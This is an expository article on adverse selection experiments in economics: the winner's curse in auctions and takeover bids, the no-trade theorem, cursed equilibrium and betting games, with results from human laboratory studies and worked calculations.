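# Ignoring What a Counterpart's Agreement Reveals: Experiments with People and Language Models

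## What it tells you when the other side agrees

People often make deals in which one side knows something the other does not. The owner of a used car knows its faults, and a government knows the real strength of its army. The informed side's consent is evidence, because what people agree to depends on what they know. A buyer who offers $1,000 for a car gets it only if the owner would rather have the $1,000, and the owners of good cars mostly would not. The buyer should therefore work out what the car is worth in the cases where the owner accepts, which can be much less than its average value. This step is called conditioning on acceptance. It is necessary under adverse selection, where the partners most willing to deal are those with whom dealing is worst for you. Since the early 1980s, economists and psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people take this step, and many do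 not. More recently, researchers have given similar problems to agents built on language models.

### The jar auctions

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran one of the early controlled tests. They auctioned jars of coins and batches of paper clips to 419 MBA students in twelve microeconomics classes at Boston University, with four auctions in each class. Each item was worth $8, which the students did not know. Students submitted a sealed bid and their best estimate of the item's value. The highest bidder paid the bid and received $8, and whoever made the closest estimate won $2. Although the estimates averaged only $5.13, the winning bid averaged $10.01, and the average winner lost $2.01.

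Individual auctions varied widely around that average. For each auction, Bazerman and Samuelson calculated the mean winning bid across every group of the announced size that the class could have formed, and in 22 of the 48 auctions it was under $8. They also warned that a few grossly inflated bids affected the results considerably.

The lots had a common value, meaning that each was worth the same to everyone but nobody knew for certain how much. When a rival bids little for such a lot, it suggests that the rival has seen something discouraging. With a private value, such as that of a painting you want for your own wall, a rival's low bid tells you nothing about how much you will enjoy it. Suppose bidders' estimates of an $8 jar are right on average and spread evenly between $4 and $12. The highest estimate will average about $10.40 among four bidders and about $11.70 among 26. Bids rise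 with estimates, so the person who overestimates most tends to win. A bidder can allow for this by asking what the jar is probably worth if her bid turns out to be the highest, and bidding less than that. The loss suffered by bidders who ignore what winning reveals is called the winner's curse.

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about bidding for drilling rights in 1971. They remarked that a company may feel fine about winning a tract against two or three rivals but should feel ill about winning one against fifty. Thaler also includes a milder form of the curse, in which the winner makes a profit but less than expected.

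The students may have lost money because they missed this inference. Bazerman and Samuelson told them how many rivals they faced, in groups that ranged from 4 to 26. The correction a winner needs grows with the group, but the bids did not fall detectably as the groups grew. This fits the explanation, though Thaler pointed out that more rivals are also a reason to bid higher in order to win at all, and the two pressures could offset each other. Some students may also have simply enjoyed winning. An auction involves too many factors to settle the matter, and a much simpler game will do better.

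### A swap that looks good and loses money

Magnani and Oprea (2026) designed such a game in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*. Two people, called Ann and Ben here, each hold an asset. One asset is worth $10 and the other $2, with even odds as to which. Each person privately receives a signal about which asset is the valuable one. A signal is right 70% of the time, and one person's signal can be wrong while the other's is right. Both then decide simultaneously whether they are willing to swap. If both agree, they exchange assets and each pays the experimenter a $2 fee. If either declines, both keep their assets and nobody pays.

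Suppose Ann's signal points to Ben's asset, which is bad news about her own. There is a 70% chance that swapping would gain her $8 and a 30% chance that it would cost her $8, so the swap looks worth

0.7 × $8 − 0.3 × $8 − $2 = $1.20.

Someone who stops here agrees to swap. But Ann gets Ben's asset only if Ben agrees as well. Suppose he reasons just as she did, and agrees only after bad news about his own asset. Out of 100 cases in which Ann has had bad news, this is what happens:

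| | Ben's asset is worth $10 | Ann's asset is worth $10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben also has bad news and agrees | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Ben has good news and refuses | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Ben agrees in 42 of the 100 cases, and in half of those Ann already held the better asset, because his bad news cancels out hers. A completed swap gains her $8 as often as it loses her $8, so after the fee she loses $2 on average. The $3.20 advantage she thought she had before the fee comes entirely from the 58 cases in which Ben refuses, and she would have gained in 49 of those. When Magnani and Oprea gave people this choice, 66% agreed to swap after bad news.

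Ann and Ben's two assets are worth $12 together both before and after a swap, and the fees take $4, so they lose $4 between them every time they swap. Whatever plans they follow, at least one of them must therefore expect to lose on the swaps that go through, and would do better by refusing to swap. So no swap takes place in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that are best replies to each other. Risk aversion does not change this, because each player exchanges one risky asset for another with the same two possible values.

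### The no-trade theorem

The swap game is a small instance of the no-trade theorem, which states that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs will not trade on private information alone. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved it for voluntary trade under any set of market rules. Their traders do not seek risk and have already arranged their holdings so that no further exchange could make one of them better off without hurting another. Each then receives private news. If it were common knowledge that the news made everyone want a new trade, the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade in exactly those circumstances. In expectation before the news arrived, that agreement would have made some of them better off and none worse off. This contradicts the assumption about their holdings, so the only trades they can agree to are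 ones that leave everyone indifferent.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the jar auctions. Without an ordinary reason to trade, a trader can only be hoping for a favourable bet, and the fact that others are willing to take the opposite side is evidence that the bet is unfavourable. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club willing to have him. Tirole (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* by adding up gains, much as above for Ann and Ben. In a purely speculative market, one trader's profit is another's loss, so traders who dislike risk stay out, and traders who are indifferent to risk may trade but expect to earn nothing.

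The least familiar assumption is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Stokey gave an example of what can happen when the chain ends at some point. In a version of it with Ann and Ben, Ben pays Ann a dollar if outcome A occurs, and Ann pays Ben a dollar if outcome B occurs. One of five reports comes in beforehand, and Ann and Ben each learn only roughly which one it is.

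| Report | Probability with A | Probability with B | Ann knows only that it is | Ben knows only that it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If report 3 comes in, Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A, so both want to bet. Ann might then consider when Ben would accept. Based on his own information, he would accept on report 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance and still wants to bet.

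Seeing the trouble takes several steps of reasoning. Ben would refuse if he knew that the report was 1. So if Ann knew only that it was 1 or 2, his acceptance would mean that it was 2, where B is three times as likely as A, and she should refuse. Ben should likewise refuse when he knows only that the report is 4 or 5, because Ann refuses on 5 and report 4 favours her. So if Ann knows only that the report is 3 or 4 and Ben accepts, she can conclude that it is 3. That is an even bet, and she will turn it down if she dislikes risk even slightly. A person who does one step of this reasoning correctly and then stops will bet, just like a person who does none.

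Trade can be rational when an assumption of the theorem fails, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a trade to a missed inference has to rule out other reasons for it. Tirole lists a taste for risk, a wish to hedge, different prior beliefs, and the presence of some irrational traders. Ordinary motives are the easiest to rule out. A farmer who sells grain before the harvest is getting rid of a risk, a motive that experimenters can remove by having people swap one risky asset for an equally risky one. A collector may want an object more than its owner does, but this doesn't arise if everyone is paid in money on the same terms.

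Differences in prior belief can also give people a reason to trade. In the swap game, Ann needs to put at least 62.5% on Ben's asset being the better one for the swap to cover its fee. Suppose she thinks that her own signal is right 75% of the time and Ben's only 60%. The bad news about her asset then outweighs the bad news about his, so she puts two thirds on Ben's asset and should swap. Overconfidence of this kind breaks the common prior, which is why experimenters announce the accuracy of the signals to everyone. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, recount that Morris and Feinberg independently showed in the 1990s that people's beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet that all of them would accept. Ruling out trade does not always require a common prior, however. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable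 Information*, notes that if it is common knowledge that one trader always knows the true value of a common-value asset, nobody will trade it with that person, whatever their priors.

Ann's beliefs about Ben's reasoning are much harder to control. If he agrees or refuses at random, his agreement tells her nothing and she can expect to gain $1.20. Even if Ben always agrees after bad news, Ann profits on average if he also agrees after good news more than about 41% of the time. So when Ann agrees, she may have missed what Ben's agreement implies, or she may have understood it but think his reasoning is too muddled for it to matter, and her choice doesn't show which.

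### Cursedness and its rivals

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, gave the missed inference a number. They call it cursedness and write it χ. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures the degree to which a player treats other people's actions as unrelated to their private information. A cursed player predicts correctly how often the others will agree. The mistake lies in the link between their agreeing and what they know. After the other side accepts, the player believes a mixture:

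belief = χ × (belief from one's own signal alone) + (1 − χ) × (belief that also conditions on acceptance).

At χ = 0 the player updates rationally, and at χ = 1 the acceptance doesn't change the player's beliefs. Eyster and Rabin have in mind a player who never properly thinks through how others use what they know, not one who takes them for fools. Magnani and Oprea, who use the same formula with a different letter, also interpret the error as a skipped step of reasoning.

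For Ann, with bad news about her own asset, the first belief is 0.7 and the second 0.5, so the mixture is 0.5 + 0.2χ and the swap seems to her to be worth 3.2χ − 2 dollars. A fully rational Ann expects to lose $2, and a fully cursed Ann expects to gain $1.20. The value is zero at χ = 0.625, which matches the 62.5% she needs to cover the fee only because of the dollar amounts chosen. At or above this χ, swapping after bad news is a cursed equilibrium, meaning that everybody does the best they can given beliefs of this kind. Ann and Ben each correctly expect the other to agree in 42 cases out of 100, but they are wrong about which cases those are.

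The used car works in the same way, except that a good car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so the no-trade theorem does not apply. In the version Eyster and Rabin use, the price is fixed at $1,000 and the car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which. The seller accepts that price only for a lemon, so a rational buyer declines. Because of this adverse selection, a good car goes unsold even though a sale would benefit both. A buyer with cursedness χ puts the chance of a good car, given that the seller agrees, at χ/2. This buyer therefore values the car at $1,500χ and agrees to buy when χ is above two thirds. The takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a firm whose value only the owner knows, has the same structure. Cursedness can also lead to too little trade, because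 a buyer who does not see that a higher price would lead owners of good cars to sell may be too reluctant to offer it.

Adding an adjustable number to any model will improve its fit to data, so a good fit for some value of χ would be weak evidence. Eyster and Rabin's evidence is stronger because, in all the experiments they analysed except for one condition in one of them, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than the rational benchmark of zero. The result is therefore unlikely to come from tuning, but it doesn't show whether the people in those experiments were ignoring the link between action and information or doing something else that looks similar.

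An alternative explanation is that players are wrong about how others reason. In level-k models, which go back to work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson in 1995, each player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Level 0 chooses at random, level 1 plays the best reply to level 0, level 2 plays the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the swap game, a level-1 Ann thinks that Ben is flipping a coin, so she takes her $1.20 at face value and agrees after bad news. A level-2 Ann expects Ben to behave like level 1 and refuses. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that players believe the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The only number to estimate is the average number of steps, which is around 1.5 in many different games.

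With that average, a two-step Ann believes that 40% of the people she might meet choose at random and the rest take one step. Ben's agreement is then weaker evidence against the swap. She expects swapping to lose her about 58 cents instead of $2, so she still refuses, as do all players who take more steps. Across all levels, about 45% of people should agree after bad news, but 66% did. If too few steps of reasoning fully explain the result, people in this game must take fewer steps than they usually do.

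Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, instead assumes that players have accurate beliefs but make random errors in their choices. They make costly errors less often, and they expect the same of everyone else. If Ben sometimes agrees by mistake, his agreement is weaker evidence that his asset is bad, so Ann expects to lose less by agreeing and does it more often too. Her expected loss also depends on how often Ben agrees, because when he seldom does, her own agreement seldom loses her money. Noise should, however, produce a mistake that no degree of cursedness would. A noisy player will sometimes agree to swap after good news about her own asset, and so pay $2 to give up what is probably the better one.

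## Bidding for a company whose owner knows its value

Ann's best choice in the swap game depended partly on how well Ben reasoned, which she could not know. The takeover game removes most of this uncertainty, because only one side has private information and that side's decision is easy. The game comes from Samuelson and Bazerman, who also ran the jar auctions. *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1984) sets out three versions of it. Most later experiments use the version described here, which appeared in print in 1985.

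The participant acts for Company A, which is considering buying Company T while T is exploring for oil. Depending on how well the exploration goes, T's shares will be worth between $0 and $100 each under its present management, with every value equally likely. Whatever the result, they will be worth 50% more under A's management. The participant must make a single offer, from $0 to $150 per share, before the result is known. T's owner sees the result and then accepts any price that is at least what the shares are worth to him.

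Suppose the buyer offers $60 a share. The owner accepts if the shares are worth $60 or less to him, which happens 60% of the time. In those cases they are worth anything from $0 to $60 to him, or $30 on average, and $45 on average to her. She therefore loses an average of $15 a share. A buyer who forgets that acceptance rules out the higher values bases her estimate on the average of all possible companies.

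| | All companies | Companies whose owner accepts $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to the owner | $50 | $30 |
| Average value to the buyer | $75 | $45 |
| Price | $60 | $60 |
| Buyer's average gain | +$15 | −$15 |

The same reasoning works for any bid B up to $100. If the owner accepts, the company is worth B/2 to him on average and 3B/4 to the buyer, so she loses B/4 on average. He accepts B% of the time, so her average loss per bid is B²/400, or $9 for a bid of $60. Bidding more than $100 only raises the price, because the owner always accepts $100. The buyer's best bid is therefore zero.

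A buyer who bids $60 can still profit from an individual purchase if the shares are worth more than $40 to the owner, which is true of one purchase in three. The most she can make is $30, and in the other two purchases she loses up to $60.

As with the used car, a sale here benefits the two sides taken together. At $60, the owner receives on average $30 more than his shares are worth to him and the buyer loses $15, for a joint gain of $15. A buyer who sensibly stays out gives up that gain. Samuelson and Bazerman noticed that their participants, by bidding too generously, reached more agreements than rational negotiators would have. Eyster and Rabin show that rational buyers would trade if the company were worth more than twice as much to them as to the owner. The average company that sells at a bid of B would then be worth more than B to the buyer, so she should bid $100 and buy every time.

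### Bids higher than a cursed buyer's

A fully cursed buyer, with χ = 1, knows that the owner will accept a bid of B in B cases out of 100, but takes the company to be worth $75 to her on average in those cases too. She therefore expects a bid to earn her

(B/100) × (75 − B).

A higher bid makes a purchase more likely but leaves less profit on it, and by her calculation the best bid is $37.50, halfway between 0 and 75. She expects to make about $14 from this bid but loses about $3.50 on average. A partly cursed buyer bids less, so no value of χ produces a bid above $37.50. With this game's numbers, Eyster and Rabin's general formula gives a bid of 150χ/(1 + 3χ) dollars, or $30 for a buyer who is half cursed.

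Most people bid more than that. Thaler summarises the 1985 results for 123 participants who had no money at stake and 66 who did. In both groups more than 90% made a positive bid and a majority bid between $50 and $75, though the participants playing for money bid somewhat less. Later groups bid similarly. In Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991), *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, the average bid began at $57 and had fallen only to $55 after twenty rounds.

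Cursedness predicts the direction of the mistake but not its size, so something else must be pushing bids up. Samuelson and Bazerman had proposed a cruder error, in which buyers treat the owner as knowing only what they know, even after being told that he knows more. An owner who knew only that the shares were worth between $0 and $100 would value them at $50 and accept anything above that. With the same information, the buyer values them at $75. Any price between $50 and $75 then seems to benefit both sides, and most people bid in that range.

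Participants' written explanations of their bids support the same conclusion. Ball and colleagues, and later Tor and Bazerman (2003), asked people to write down their reasoning. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, paraphrase a typical answer: the company is worth 50 on average, which makes it 75 to me, so if I offer 65 "we both make handsome profits". This bidder wants the owner to profit too, but overlooks that the owner knows the company's value and will accept $65 only if it is worth no more than that to him. A buyer whose $65 offer is accepted loses $16.25 on average, though she expects to make $10.

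People don't always know why they chose a number, and may invent a reason afterwards. A paraphrase of a typical answer also doesn't show how many people gave it. Still, the stated reasoning leads to the bids people made, and cursedness in its strict form does not. A cursed buyer knows that a bid of $50 will fail half the time, while the buyer in the written answers assumes the owner will accept. Someone who has watched many such sales could plausibly know how often owners accept, but most participants in these experiments had watched none.

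### When the same mistake makes people bid too little

A liking for bidding or winning might explain all of these results, but it would lead people to bid too much whatever the company might be worth, whereas a missed inference can also lead them to bid too little. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman used this difference in *The Loser's Curse* (1994), keeping the buyer's 50% advantage but changing the range of possible values.

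The range matters because it determines whether the best bid is above or below the average company's value to its owner. A buyer who raises her bid by one cent pays a cent more for every company she would have bought anyway, but gains a few extra companies whose owners were holding out for just that price. These companies are worth her bid to their owners, so they are worth one and a half times her bid to her. A cursed buyer assumes they are average. If the best bid is below the average value to owners, she overrates the extra companies and bids too high. If it is above that average, she underrates them and bids too low. If the two are equal, she bids correctly despite her mistake.

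When all values in the range are equally likely, the number of companies the buyer would have got anyway is proportional to the distance between her bid and the lowest possible value. Her best bid is the one at which her profit on an extra company, which is half the bid, equals that distance. That bid is twice the lowest value, provided the range extends that far. Eyster and Rabin report what Holt and Sherman's participants did, alongside the two predictions.

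| Range of values to the owner | Average value to the owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6 | 3.75 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When values range from 1.50 to 6, a bid of 3 buys a third of the companies. These are worth 2.25 on average to their owners and about 3.38 to the buyer, so she makes an average of 0.375 per purchase, or 0.125 per bid. A cursed buyer expects the companies she buys to be worth about 5.63 to her on average, whatever she bids. She bids 3.56, expecting to make more than 2 per purchase, and makes 0.23. She buys more often than she would with a bid of 3, but her average earnings per bid fall to 0.107. This is the milder form of the winner's curse, in which the buyer still profits but by less than she expected.

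When values range from 1 to 3, the best bid is 2, which buys half the companies and earns an average of 0.25 on each. The cursed buyer also bids 2, though she expects to earn 1 on each, four times the actual profit. Her beliefs are as wrong as before, but the mistake doesn't reduce her profit. Participants bid 2.03 on average, so they no longer generally bid too high.

When the companies' values to their owners range from 0.50 to 1, the winner's curse becomes what Holt and Sherman called a loser's curse. The buyer should bid 1 and get every company. The companies are worth 0.75 on average to their owners and 1.125 to her, so her average profit is 0.125. The cursed buyer thinks that she would get the same average quality at a lower price, so she offers 0.81. At that price she buys only about 62% of the companies and misses the best ones. Her earnings again fall to 0.107 per bid. Participants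 bid even less, 0.74 on average.

A taste for bidding or winning would push bids up, so it cannot explain an average bid of 0.74 when the best bid was 1. It also cannot easily explain why overbidding vanished in the one range where the missed inference does no harm. These results are strong evidence against the taste explanation but weaker evidence about exactly what error people make. The average bid in each row is within 0.03 of the average value to the owner. A buyer who thinks the owner knows no more than she does would offer that average, because such an owner would accept it. But people who picked numbers at random from each range would produce the same averages. In the lowest range, there is also no reason to bid more than 1, so careless bids could only pull the average down.

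Random bidding does not easily explain the results of the original game, though. Participants could bid anything from $0 to $150, and most bid between $50 and $75, a sixth of that range. The three averages, the clustering of bids and the written reasons are all what one would expect if people priced the average company and assumed that its owner did too.

### Changing the game

Grosskopf, Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman tried to eliminate the error by helping participants understand the problem, but reported in *On the Robustness of the Winner's Curse Phenomenon* (2007) that none of their attempts worked. They gave people versions with different numbers to compare, supplied a full history of past choices and results, and let them face a human owner instead of a computer program. Charness and Levin mention that Colin Camerer gave analytically skilled students a version with only three possible values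 in pilot experiments at Caltech, which made the error less common but did not eliminate it.

A buyer in real life would probably ask the owner what the company is worth. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2015) added a simple form of this in *Experience and Gender Effects in an Acquiring-a-Company Experiment Allowing for Value Messages*. The owner first sent the buyer a number, true or false, as the company's value. The buyer then offered a price, which the owner accepted or refused. Both knew the owner's value as a fraction of the buyer's. This fraction is two thirds in the original game, but here it varied from 10% to 90% from round to round.

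In theory the message should make no difference. The owner of a bad company would accept any price that the owner of a good company would accept, so owners of bad companies would benefit from sending whatever message draws the highest offer. A rational buyer therefore ignores the message. She should offer enough to buy every company if the owner's fraction is below one half, and offer nothing if it is above.

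Di Cagno and colleagues recruited 376 students at Jena University, half of them as owners and half as buyers, who played 30 rounds with changing partners. They paid each student for one round chosen at random. Owners overstated the company's value in 71% of messages and told the truth in 16%. They understated it in the remaining 12% or so, which puzzled the researchers because an owner gains nothing by doing so. True messages persisted, making up 18% of the total in the last ten rounds.

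Buyers still responded to messages. In a companion study where students played the game only once, higher messages led to significantly higher offers. In the 30-round study, buyers grew more suspicious over time. The share of offers so low that an owner whose message was true would have had to refuse them rose from half in the first ten rounds to 65% in the last ten. The share at or above the company's full value to the buyer fell from 31% to 23%. Owners accepted 99% of these offers, showing no sign of turning down a high price to spare the buyer a loss.

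Not all of those losses were mistakes, because even the best price sometimes buys a bad company. The growing suspicion is also not quite the inference that the takeover game requires, because a buyer who learns to disregard inflated messages still has to work out which owners will accept her price, as in the original game. It is easier to see that an owner has a motive to exaggerate than that his acceptance is bad news, perhaps because most people have met a seller who exaggerates.

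Freer conversation does more to raise the two sides' combined gains. In a 1998 study by Valley and co-workers, described by Di Cagno and colleagues, participants in a takeover game bargained face to face, by telephone or in writing. Communication increased the joint gains, most of all for those who met in person, who also shared the gains more fairly. Because promises, embarrassment and goodwill can affect such conversations, we cannot tell from the results whether buyers had understood the adverse selection or simply met an honest owner.

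Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, works out what cursed players would do when the buyer also has private information. In this model, how much information passes between the two sides and how efficiently they trade depend on how unequal their information is and how large the stakes are.

### Small stakes, a best bid of zero and the wish to play

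One objection economists have raised to reading these results as a failure of reasoning is that participants had too little to lose. Playing for money did lower bids in the 1985 experiment, but most people still bid in the losing range. In Charness and Levin's experiment, where a computer took the place of the owner, the stakes were modest but not trivial. Participants had a $15 allowance to bid with, and the researchers calculated that someone bidding at random would lose about $3.70 of it on average in each half of the session. Mistakes cost much less in Holt and Sherman's ranges, where the fully cursed bid earned only 14% less than the best one. Weak incentives might explain why people did not take more care there, but they would not explain why people bid too high in one range and too low in another.

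Real takeovers involve much higher stakes than laboratory experiments. Thaler discusses the work of Richard Roll, who suggested in 1986 that acquiring firms overestimate their targets. At the time, the evidence showed that the target's shareholders made significant profits while the buyer's shareholders gained little or nothing. This could happen because buyers overlooked what a seller's agreement reveals, or because several rational buyers bid the price up until no gain was left, so the evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

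A better objection is that the best bid, zero, is at the bottom of the permitted range, so any error makes the average bid too high. Charness and Levin therefore changed the range of values to 20 through 119. The best bid is then 40, which earns 5 on an average purchase, and participants can err in either direction. Of 1,560 bids, 83% were above 40 and 15% below it. In another group, which had fuller instructions and more worked examples, the figures were 88% and 9%. If participants had bid at random, about a fifth of their mistakes would have been low bids, but the share was smaller in both groups. The average bids were about 63 and 68, just above the break-even point of 60.

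Moving the range also helps with the complaint that bidding zero is dull. People who have come to a laboratory to take part may not want to sit out, even if they know they should. With values starting at 20, the right bid leads to a purchase in about a fifth of rounds, so participants can buy sometimes without giving up money. Some of their behaviour still looks like a wish to buy more often. After rounds in which they bought nothing, participants raised their next bid 46% of the time and lowered it 19% of the time.

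To find out how much of the overbidding such a wish could explain, Charness and Levin offered another 86 people a choice between lotteries. The lotteries had the same prizes and odds as four possible bids in a simplified game, where the company could have only two values, but choosing one didn't require thinking about who would sell at what price. People who enjoyed the gamble could still take it, yet 80% chose the lottery that matched the best bid. When people faced the same odds in a bidding problem, only about 30% to 60% of their bids were the best one, depending on the version and the instructions. A taste for risk or for action could explain the 20% who chose badly among the lotteries, but not the rest of the overbidding.

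## Bets, swaps and matches that one side should refuse

In the takeover game, only the owner had private information, and a sale at the right price could benefit both sides. In most of the experiments in this section, each player knows something the other does not, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Theory then predicts no deals, so every deal people make departs from it.

### A bet that unravels

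In the betting game, two people with partial knowledge of the same facts decide whether to bet against each other. In the version below, one of four equally likely states, A to D, occurs. Ann and Ben each learn something about which one, then say whether they want to bet. The bet takes place only if both say yes.

| State | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Ann knows only that it is | Ben knows only that it is |
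|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +32 | −32 | A or B | A |
| B | −28 | +28 | A or B | B or C |
| C | +20 | −20 | C or D | B or C |
| D | −16 | +16 | C or D | D |

Ann gains 2 on average when she knows that the state is A or B, and also when she knows that it is C or D. Ben gains 4 on average when he knows that it is B or C, and he is sure to gain 16 in D. Players who look only at these averages will always bet, except Ben in state A, who knows he would lose 32.

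Ben's refusal in A is enough to rule out all the other bets. If Ann knows only that the state is A or B, Ben will accept only in B, where she loses 28, so she should refuse. If Ben knows only that it is B or C, Ann will now accept only in C, where he loses 20, so he should refuse too. If Ann knows only that it is C or D, Ben will accept only in D, where she loses 16, so she should refuse, which leaves Ben with nobody to bet with in D, where he would have won. At each step a player infers something about the state from the other's willingness to accept, and each step after the first works only if the other player has completed the previous one.

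People often don't reason far enough to refuse such bets. *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2011) describes two of the experiments. Sonsino, Erev and Gilat found that participants bet frequently and that betting declined only slowly over the rounds. Søvik repeated their experiment with changes that included higher stakes and asking participants to decide in advance whether to bet for each piece of information they might receive. Her participants bet much less often, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps of reasoning.

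Neither a taste for risk nor limited reasoning seems to explain all the betting. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) made the alternative to betting a gamble too, so refusing was no longer safe, but people still often bet when they should have refused. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) studied games in which the two players together lose money by betting. People bet a lot even where those who reasoned little and disliked losses should have refused.

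An experiment in which refusing is always the right answer has the same weakness as a takeover game in which the best bid is zero. Any careless mistake counts as too much betting, and participants may doubt that researchers would invite them to a laboratory to do nothing.

### Which payoffs people look at

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, dealt with this weakness by using five sets of payoffs in a game with three equally likely states, A, B and C. Ann learns only whether the state is C, and Ben learns only whether it is A. Each can bet or take a sure amount, and both get the sure amount unless both bet. In half of the positions where a player is unsure of the state, the right choice is to bet.

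In one payoff set, the sure amount is 10. Ben would get 0 by betting in state A, so he refuses there. If Ann knows only that the state is A or B, a bet can happen only in B, where she would get less than 10, so she should refuse too. This takes her one step of reasoning about Ben. Ben needs two steps when he knows only that the state is B or C, because he has to work out whether Ann would bet when she cannot tell A from B, and that depends on what she expects him to do in A.

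Fifty-eight students at Caltech and UCLA each played 40 rounds and learned the outcome after every round. The table's figures for one and two steps cover only the cases where a player who simply averaged her own possible payoffs would have made the wrong choice.

| What the player knows | Reasoning needed | Right choice, Caltech | Right choice, UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | None about the other player | 99% | 96% |
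| Two possible states | One step | 63% | 48% |
| Two possible states | Two steps | 27% | 22% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the results for two steps are much worse than chance. Brocas and colleagues report that participants sometimes bet when they should have refused and sometimes refused when they should have bet, a pattern that a general love of betting would not produce. The error rates were similar to those in the earlier betting experiments.

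To see how people reached their choices, the researchers hid each payoff in an on-screen box that a participant could open only by moving the mouse into it and holding down the button. When Ben knows that the state is B or C, he still needs to open the box with his own payoff in A, because that payoff determines whether he would have bet in A, and therefore what Ann does. Few people would check it unless they were thinking about the problem from Ann's side.

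In positions that required two steps, participants opened all the necessary boxes 63% of the time at Caltech and 53% at UCLA. Even then, they chose correctly only about a third of the time, compared with about 14% when they had not opened them all. People who looked at the right payoffs made better choices, but this does not prove that looking caused the improvement, because careful people may both look more and reason better.

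Brocas and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the participants into four groups by what they looked at and what they chose.

| Share of participants | One step: looked and chose correctly | Two steps: looked and chose correctly | Two steps: missed a necessary payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 95% | 58% | 15% |
| 21% | 73% | 21% | 8% |
| 31% | 57% | 15% | 41% |
| 36% | 18% | 4% | 76% |

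The top group behaves roughly like level-3 players in the level-k model, the 31% group like level 2 and the bottom group like level 1. The 21% group doesn't fit any level, because its members looked at everything a level-3 player would but chose like level 2, which suggests they made mistakes in the inference. The bottom group mostly compared the average of their own payoffs with the sure amount. Level-1 players do this because they think others choose at random, and fully cursed players do it because they ignore the link between what others choose and what they know. The records of what people looked at can't distinguish between these two explanations.

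The best reasoners earned less than the two middle groups because so many opponents departed from theory that the theoretically correct choice was the profitable one in one-step positions but not in two-step positions. The bottom group earned the least. Behaviour did not change much when another 40 students were shown all the payoffs, or when the stakes were multiplied by five for another 20, so neither the effort of opening boxes nor small rewards can explain the results.

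### When the players set the price

In the betting game the terms are fixed, but real traders also choose prices. This gives an uninformed player some protection, because a seller who fears that buyers know more can ask a higher price. Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *No trade*, tested whether people use this protection. Their seller owns an asset that is worth the same to seller and buyer. Each receives a private signal, and the two signals together determine the value exactly. Because pooling their signals would remove all uncertainty, neither has a reason to trade as insurance, so theory predicts no trade whatever their attitudes to risk. Players nevertheless traded in 19% to 35% of cases, depending on how the signals determined the value and on the trading rules.

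An earlier version of the paper, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), describes the design in detail. 86 Princeton students played 20 rounds, switching between the roles of buyer and seller. Signals were whole numbers from 0 to 100. In some sessions the asset was worth the average of the two signals, in others the lower one, and in others the higher one. Either the seller named a price for the buyer to accept or refuse, or both named prices at the same time and traded at the seller's price if the buyer's was at least as high.

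Suppose a seller has a signal of 40 and the asset is worth the average of her signal and the buyer's. The buyer's signal could be anything from 0 to 100, so the asset is worth between 20 and 70, and 45 on average. A price of 60 seems to give her a profit of 15. But if only buyers with signals above 80 accept it, the assets sold at that price are worth about 65 on average, and she loses about 5 per sale. She can rule out a loss only by asking for at least 70.

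Sellers asked for less than this kind of safe price about 70% of the time. In the sessions where the value was the average and the seller named the price, sellers would have gained about 14 points per round if every buyer had accepted, but they lost 1.5 because buyers with high signals accepted more often. Sellers lost money in five of the six combinations of value rule and trading method, and buyers gained what the sellers lost.

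Buyers made money on average, so it would be wrong to assume that both players in every trade missed the inference. One player's mistake gives the other a reason to trade. The overall trade rate understates how common the errors were, because in about half of the pairings the buyer's signal was lower than the seller's, which left almost no room for a deal even between naive players. When the buyer's signal was higher, pairs traded between 32% and 58% of the time. A cursed equilibrium model reproduced some, but not all, of these results.

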